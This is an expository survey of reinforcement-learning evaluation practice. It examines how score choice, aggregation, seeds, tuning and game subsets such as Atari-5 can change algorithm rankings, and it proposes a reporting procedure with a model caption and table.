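Lhéritier and Bondoux's algorithm, CR-DQN, had a median of 201%, 19 points above QR-DQN-1. This suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one, because CR-DQN had only three seeds and QR-DQN-1's score differed by 29 points between two sets of runs.

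The gap between C51 and DQN also depends on the version of DQN. The original DQN was trained with an older optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the network). Agarwal and colleagues included a DQN trained with the newer optimiser Adam, which QR-DQN also uses. This DQN's intervals overlapped with C51's, and so did much of their profiles. Part of C51's large lead in older tables may therefore come from the optimiser. We can't tell how much, because the new comparison also used sticky actions and final scores.

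Agarwal and colleagues found other published rankings that rested on too few runs. M-IQN, a successor of IQN, was run three times per game. Its published median was higher than Rainbow's, but the two algorithms' intervals overlapped strongly. On Atari 100k, OTR, another variant of Rainbow, scored higher than DER in published results from five runs. With 100 runs per game, DER seemed to be better.

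Agarwal and colleagues also examined nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. For eight of the nine, the original paper had reported an improvement over at least one of the others. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. This method shows how stable a ranking is, because it gives the probability that an algorithm comes first, second and so on.

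### The choice of tasks and the tuning budget

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* covers more comparisons than any of the Atari papers. It reports on 162,864 policies, trained with ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded data using nearly a million GPU hours. The algorithms learned from the recordings without trying actions themselves. Every score comes from the final checkpoint, tested over 100 episodes, so the study doesn't show how a best-checkpoint score would change the rankings.

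The researchers say that the metric, the data and the tuning budget can change which algorithm looks best. They mostly analyze the data and the tuning budget, since others had already studied metrics. But the metric does matter in one of their results, on a group of simulated movement tasks. An algorithm called IQL had the highest IQM there, while ACT, the imitation method that also appeared in BiGym 2.0, had the smallest optimality gap.

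One study tested the choice of data by ranking the algorithms on thousands of random subsets of its 57 datasets with continuous actions. ACT ranked first on the full set. An algorithm other than ACT ranked first on both IQM and optimality gap in 24.7% of subsets with 10 datasets, 20.8% of those with 15, 15.5% of those with 20, and about 10% of those with 25. The study also searched for subsets that favoured particular algorithms, and found sets of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ clearly won on both metrics. Published evaluations often use about that many datasets.

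The rankings also depended on whether the recordings came from people, trained agents or hand-written programs. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.16 to 0.17 between rankings based on data from different sources, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Many of these groups had only four to eight datasets, so low agreement is partly to be expected.

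With settings from the original papers, BCQ was ahead of IQL on 49 datasets. After the researchers tuned both algorithms, IQL was ahead on IQM and optimality gap. The two comparisons also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

The study also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So if one algorithm has a poor setting, running more seeds can make the comparison precise but leave it unfair.

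With continuous actions, 25 to 50 trials were enough to find most of the possible improvement, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari data, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best score kept rising. These numbers may not apply to agents that collect their own experience, for which one trial can take days.

### The missing comparison on Atari

No published study seems to compare best-agent and online rankings from the same Atari runs, though a wider search might find one that does. Dabney and colleagues used both kinds of score, but they give the online results only as curves, with no table of final scores to compare with the best-agent table.

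Lhéritier and Bondoux also used both kinds of score, and CR-DQN did better than QR-DQN on each. But the online curves cover only four games, while the best-agent median covers 57, so this agreement is weak evidence of how the two rankings compare over the full benchmark.

The closest same-run comparisons come from simulated robots. On Half-Cheetah, five methods ranked in the same order whether they were scored by their best policy or by the average over their last ten. In BiGym 2.0, four methods ranked in the same order by best checkpoint and by the last five checkpoints, on average over nine tasks, although two of them swapped places on one task.

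A researcher could make the missing comparison with the DQN Zoo files by taking each run's highest score and the average of its last ten tests, then summarising both over games in the same way. C51 and QR-DQN-1 would be the most interesting pair, since their best-agent medians differ by only one point. The highest test scores would still be partly due to luck, because the agents can't be retested from the files.

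### When a ranking can change

For the best-agent score and the final score, the condition is simple. Let F be an algorithm's final score and D its drop from the peak to the end, so that its best-agent score is F + D. If algorithm A has the higher final score, algorithm B has the higher best-agent score only when

D(B) − D(A) > F(A) − F(B).

In words, B's drop must exceed A's by more than A's lead at the end. The table applies this to results from earlier sections. The last column is the leader's advantage on the best score, which equals its advantage at the end minus the difference in drops.

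| Ahead at the end | Behind at the end | Lead at the end | Difference in drops | Lead on the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEP-PG, Half-Cheetah (noise on network) | DDPG (noise on network) | 779 | 106 | 673 |
| CQN-AS, nine BiGym tasks | DEAS | 9.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Diffusion Policy, moving one plate | ACT | 1.6 | 4.3 | −2.7 |

The order changes only in the last row, where the lead at the end was small. In the second row, DEAS drops much more than CQN-AS, but not by enough to change their order.

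A drop can come from luck, as in the earlier example of a noisy and a steady algorithm, or from real decline, as in Centipede. The formula applies to both, but a retest removes only the reversals caused by luck. When the decline is real, both rankings are correct because they measure different things.

For summaries across games, the spread of scores matters more than the drop. Suppose algorithms A and B each have one score per game. If A's performance profile is never below B's, A is at least as good as B on the mean, the median, the IQM and the optimality gap. Two of these summaries can therefore rank the algorithms in opposite orders only if the profiles cross. Even then the summaries may agree, because the crossing may be too small or in a range that doesn't affect one of them.

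One extreme game can give one algorithm the higher mean and the other the higher median. If A beats B by 27 points in each of 56 games, B still has the higher mean when it wins the 57th by more than 1,512 points. A margin that large is plausible in Atari games with a low human reference score. Win counts and the probability of improvement can rank the algorithms differently from the other summaries even when the profiles don't cross, as in the earlier three-game example.

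The third condition concerns noise between runs. If the true difference between two algorithms is d, and the error in its estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation e, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is Φ(−d/e). This is 31% when d is half of e, 16% when they are equal, and 2% when d is twice e.

The chance of ranking two algorithms in the wrong order can vary a lot between pairs on the same benchmark. In results from Agarwal and colleagues with five runs per game, the 95% interval for the lead of DrQ with standard exploration settings over DER was 0.01 to 0.21. The interval for SPR's lead over DrQ with its original settings was −0.09 to 0.18. If the true differences are at the midpoints of these intervals, a new experiment of the same size would get the first pair in the wrong order about 2% of the time and the second about 26% of the time.

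### When the choice is harmless

The choice of score doesn't affect the order when one algorithm is clearly ahead in every game and throughout training. Best and final scores also give similar results when all the algorithms are still improving at the end, because the best checkpoint is then usually one of the last. In the 2017 table, QR-DQN-1 is first in all four columns, so the winner is the same whichever of those summaries is used. The later DQN Zoo result shows that such agreement doesn't rule out differences between runs.

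In *Absolute Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked algorithms over two time windows and got the same order. Their algorithm, APO, is designed to raise both the average reward and a lower limit that most episodes should exceed. They compared it on 62 Atari games with PPO, A2C and TRPO, an older algorithm that PPO simplifies. As in the PPO paper, they counted wins over all of training and over its last part, here the last 100 rounds. They did the same for the worst rewards.

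| Score | APO wins | PPO wins | TRPO wins | A2C wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, all of training | 26 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Average reward, last 100 rounds | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst reward, all of training | 26 | 24 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst reward, last 100 rounds | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The order is the same in all four rows, but APO's lead over PPO on average reward grows from 4 games to 12 when the window moves to the end of training. The same change also gave PPO fewer wins over ACER in the 2017 comparison. In both papers, PPO seems to learn quickly and then lose part of its lead.

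Even a stable order can depend on which other algorithms are included in the comparison. If TRPO were left out, its ten wins in the first row would go to the runners-up in those games. PPO would overtake APO if it was the runner-up in at least eight of them. In the second row, PPO would only draw level with APO even if it gained all twelve of TRPO's wins.

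## A reporting procedure from raw logs to tables and figures

Researchers should choose a score before they see any results, because the choice can change which algorithm looks better. The procedure below begins before training and ends with the release of the data. Its running example compares algorithms A and B on 57 games, with five runs per game and 200 million training frames per run.

### The steps in order

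1. Write down the primary score, its window and the order in which it combines seeds and games. A score chosen after training may be the one that happens to favour the new algorithm. In the example, each run contributes its average training score over the last 20 million frames, and the primary score is the IQM of an algorithm's 285 runs.
2. Fix the games, seeds, exploration rate, episode time limit and number of training frames. Patterson and colleagues recommend a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed number of episodes, partly because running times then stay predictable.
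3. Log the training score and the test score of every run after each million frames, with the number of episodes behind each average. Other researchers can then compute summaries that nobody planned, and the episode counts help them judge how noisy each average is.
4. Count test frames separately from training frames. They are part of a method's cost if the tests decide which network to keep.
5. Plot the online scores without a running maximum, and report the final score. The curve shows any decline, and the fixed window prevents a choice in hindsight.
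6. To add a best-agent score, choose each run's checkpoint by its test scores, test that checkpoint on new episodes, and report only the new result. This removes the luck in the highest test score.
7. Draw percentile curves with bands, and a performance profile for the final scores. The curves show how strong and weak results develop, and the profile shows whether one algorithm leads over the whole range.
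8. Give the results for each game, because percentiles and profiles hide which games improved.
9. Include every run, even the failures, and release the logs. Leaving out bad runs would make an algorithm look more reliable than it is.

The window in the example follows Lintunen and Machado, who average the last 10% of training. In a run of 200 million frames, this window holds about 185 episodes even if each lasts half an hour. Researchers also have to choose how to weight the episodes. Patterson and colleagues record the return of the current episode at every step, so a long episode counts for more than a short one. If an agent scores 10 in an episode of 1,000 frames and 50 in one of 3,000 frames, the average per episode is 30 and the average per frame is 40. In games where good players survive longer, averaging over frames gives a higher score than averaging over episodes.

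For the retest, researchers need to store only one checkpoint per run instead of all 200, if they save the network whenever its test score beats every earlier one and overwrite the previous copy. Retesting 285 networks for 100 episodes each takes at most 3.1 billion frames, compared with 28.5 billion for the periodic tests. The retest needs different episode seeds from the periodic tests. Zhang and colleagues gave this problem as one reason for not using best checkpoints in BiGym 2.0, since the choice would have depended on the same seeds as the evaluation.

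Results for single games also depend on how researchers combine the seeds. Lintunen and Machado report the median, IQM and mean over seeds in three separate tables. In Private Eye, their agent Wayfarer and DreamerV3 have nearly equal medians, at 40,468 and 39,990 points, but Wayfarer has a higher mean, at 34,418 points compared with 26,287.

Patterson and colleagues compare failed runs to rats that perform badly in maze experiments. Researchers commonly exclude such rats because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping a run.

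*MHWA* (2026) tests an agent on 14 games with three seeds and lists the score of every run, so readers can see how much the runs differ. In Atlantis, the runs scored about 3.32 million, 1.08 million and 0.67 million points, and the mean of 1.69 million is far from all three. The IQMs of the three seeds are 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844, which average 0.868. The IQM of all the runs together is 0.884, with a 95% interval from 0.736 to 1.031.

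Releasing the trained networks along with the score logs lets other researchers run new experiments on the agents, which the logs alone don't allow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents, mostly ones that other researchers had published, on simplified games, such as a version of Freeway in which the cars stand still. Every type of agent did worse overall on the simplified games than on the originals.

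### A model caption

The following caption would suit a figure of percentile curves for the example:

> Lines show the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of human-normalised training scores over 57 Atari games for algorithms A and B. Each algorithm has five runs per game (seeds 1 to 5) of 200 million frames each. A run's score at each point is the unweighted mean over the training episodes that ended in the preceding million frames. We normalise the scores with the references in Table 1, average the five runs of each game, and then take percentiles of the 57 averages with linear interpolation. Epsilon falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4 million frames and then stays there. Sticky actions have probability 0.25. Agents use all 18 actions and get no signal for lost lives. Episodes end at game over or after 108,000 frames. We do not smooth the curves or select checkpoints. Bands are pointwise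 95% percentile intervals from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of whole runs within each game, and they reflect variation between seeds on these 57 games.

If several figures share the same game settings, the paper can describe those settings in one paragraph. Each caption should still give the number of runs, the order of aggregation and the meaning of the band, since these often differ between figures.

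Some recent captions come close to this. In *SUN*, the caption of the main summary figure describes the curves as IQMs over all runs of all but one environment, computed at 20 points in training, with bands from 50,000 resamples of the seeds within each environment. It also gives the reason the horizontal axis shows the fraction of training: the environments train for different numbers of steps. A caption in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* gives the selection rule, which is that each Atari game's score summarises the best 25% of the hyperparameter settings tried, so readers know not to expect that score from an arbitrary setting.

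Captions within one paper can vary a lot in how much detail they give. In the caption for their MinAtar table, Martinez and colleagues specify the IQM, 30 seeds, the last 10% of training and a 95% bootstrap interval. Their caption for the full-size games reads only "Atari-5 Average Episodic Return", and the five seeds and 200 million frames are given in the text.

### A model table header

A table of individual games can show the final score and the retested best-agent score side by side, as long as the header distinguishes them. The reference scores below are real, but the results are invented.

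| Game | Random and human references | Algorithm | Final score, mean of 5 runs | Lowest and highest run | Normalised final score | Retested best-agent score, mean of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 and 30.5 | A | 360 | 310 and 402 | 12.4 | 388 |
| Breakout | 1.7 and 30.5 | B | 340 | 331 and 349 | 11.7 | 352 |

A note under the table would supply the rest:

> The final score is the mean score of all training episodes that ended between 180 and 200 million frames, with epsilon at 0.01. For the retested best-agent score, we chose the checkpoint in each run with the highest of 200 test scores (500,000 frames each, epsilon 0.001) and tested it on 100 new episodes with the same epsilon. Each run used 200 million training frames, 100 million test frames and up to 10.8 million retest frames. Other settings are as in Figure 1.

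### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers follow parts of this procedure. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. The table lists one of their experiments, which used the C51 algorithm, alongside four others. The last row covers MeanQ-BBF, the ensemble by Feigenbaum and colleagues, which combines five copies of the BBF agent.

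| Paper | Games or tasks | Runs for each | What the main score covers | Summary | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lintunen and Machado | 10 | 5 | Last 10% of training | Mean, median, IQM, optimality gap | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Palenicek and colleagues, C51 | 26 | 3 | Evaluation at 5 million frames, and average over the whole curve | IQM | 95% stratified bootstrap interval |
| Martinez and colleagues, MinAtar | 4 | 30 | Last 10% of training | IQM for each game | 95% bootstrap interval |
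| Zhang and colleagues, robot tasks | 9 | 3 | Last five checkpoints | Mean success rate | Standard error |
| Feigenbaum and colleagues | 26 | 5 | Not specified | IQM, performance profile | 95% bootstrap interval |

Four of the five papers state which part of training their main score covers, and none of those four uses the best checkpoint for that score. Five papers are too few to show how common this is. The number of runs ranges from 3 to 30.

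MeanQ-BBF has an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for BBF and 0.72 for a single network about as large as the whole ensemble. Feigenbaum and colleagues give intervals, a profile and results for each game, but their description of the experiment doesn't specify the checkpoint or the number of episodes behind each score. The comparison between the three agents can still be fair if they were all scored by the same rule, but readers who don't know the rule can't safely compare 0.96 with a score from another paper.

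The evidence for MeanQ-BBF's lead is also mixed. It won 15 of 26 games, but two equally good algorithms would produce a split at least that uneven about 56% of the time. It used about eight times as much computing as BBF. The BBF baseline of 0.84 comes from a version that makes two learning updates per step, whereas BBF's best published results used eight.

Some papers report a second score from the same runs, which can change how algorithms compare. When Lintunen and Machado scored algorithms by the area under the learning curve instead of the last 10% of training, IQN and Rainbow swapped places in the ranking. Palenicek and colleagues tested PQN, which learns from many copies of a game at once without storing old experience. With ten seeds on 26 games, PQN reached a final IQM of 4.59 with batch normalisation and 4.14 with the usual layer normalisation. Over training as a whole, the two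 versions performed about equally well.

### Using older published tables

Copying a competing algorithm's score from an older table saves a lot of training but can distort the comparison. In 2022, Lindenberg and colleagues introduced an algorithm called C2D, which had a median score of 133% in their experiments, against 147% for Rainbow. Aitchison and colleagues point out that Rainbow's median was 223% in the published results they collected, and suspect that the game settings differed. C2D's median is 90% of Rainbow's from the same experiments, but only 60% of the older figure.

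One solution is to train the new algorithm with the old table's settings and compute the same statistic, even if it is a best-agent score without a retest. Researchers have to check the training length, test epsilon, number of checkpoints, starting conditions, available actions, time limit, treatment of lost lives and reference scores. This comparison belongs in a separate table so that it doesn't replace the primary score. If the old table has only one run per game, researchers can't compute an interval for the rival's score on new seeds, so a small lead is weak evidence that the new algorithm is better.

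If the old runs are public, researchers can instead recompute the scores. Lintunen and Machado took the DQN, Rainbow and IQN runs from DQN Zoo and the DreamerV3 runs from its original publication, and averaged each run's scores over the last 10% of training. DreamerV3 had between four and six runs per game, so they used the first four in every game. This rule gives each game equal weight and selects runs without regard to their scores.

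Recomputing can't change the conditions under which the old agents trained. The DQN Zoo agents had no sticky actions, chose from a smaller set of actions and received information about lost lives, while Wayfarer trained under harder conditions. Lintunen and Machado disclose these differences and say they may favour the older agents. Wayfarer's lead over Rainbow and IQN is therefore unlikely to come from easier settings, but the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

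Public runs may also cover only some of the games. Blüml and colleagues found released agents for 17 games, but C51 agents for only 12 of them. A fair ranking that includes C51 would use those 12 games for every algorithm.

If the old protocol is unclear and the runs are not available, it is better not to rank the new algorithm against the published number. The paper can still quote that number and list the missing details.

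### What to cut on a small budget

The periodic tests are the first thing to cut, along with the best-agent score that depends on them. The tests take up a third of all frames in the example, and the final training score doesn't need them. Next, side experiments can use fewer and shorter runs. Lintunen and Machado used five runs of 200 million frames for their main comparison but three runs of 100 million for versions of Wayfarer with parts removed, so each of those versions needed only 30% as many frames.

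To save computing, it is usually better to cut games than to go below five runs per game, because intervals from three runs are too narrow. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that training Rainbow once on each of the 57 games takes 13,680 GPU hours and costs between $10,670 and $35,759 in rented computing. Five games would take 1,200 GPU hours. A five-game study with ten runs per game needs 50 runs per algorithm, compared with 285 for five runs on each of the 57 games. Shortening the training should come last, because it changes the question from how well an algorithm eventually plays to how fast it learns.

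Aitchison and colleagues collected published scores for 62 algorithms to find small sets of games that represent the full benchmark. They set negative scores to zero and converted each normalised score x, in per cent, to log₁₀(1 + x). For every possible set of five games, they fitted a weighted sum that predicts the median over all games, and kept the set with the lowest error on algorithms left out of the fit. They built the other sets around these five games.

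| Set | Games | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 27% |
| Atari-3 | Atari-1 plus Battle Zone and Phoenix | 14% |
| Atari-5 | Atari-3 plus Double Dunk and Q*bert | 10% |
| Atari-10 | Atari-5 plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid | 7% |
| Early DQN set | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders | 39% |

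The choice of games matters more than their number, since Name This Game alone predicts the median better than the seven games used in the early DQN experiments do. Aitchison and colleagues suggest tuning hyperparameters on three other games, Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge, so that the five test games don't influence the settings.

An Atari-5 score is a weighted combination on a logarithmic scale, so a plain average over the five games does not give the same result. Researchers should compare Atari-5 scores only with each other, because their errors differ from those of a measured median. They can calculate the score for an older algorithm without new training if the published table includes all five games.

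A smaller set of games makes it harder to separate similar algorithms. In the results that Aitchison and colleagues collected, IQN had a higher median than Rainbow, 237% to 227%, but a lower Atari-5 score, 215 to 225. In the C2D experiments, IQN's median was 18% higher than C51's, yet their Atari-5 scores were 95 and 96. Any subset has this problem to some extent, because two algorithms whose results differ only on an omitted game get the same score.

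Atari-5 also predicts results poorly in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so researchers who claim progress on exploration have to test those games separately. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) adds seven games to Atari-5 and gives a reason for each. For example, it includes Centipede because the game's images change constantly. The reasons help readers judge the selection, but an average over the 12 games is still not an estimate of the score on the full benchmark.

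With only five games, percentile curves are no longer useful, because the 10th percentile depends almost entirely on the two lowest scores. Five separate plots take little space and can show every run.
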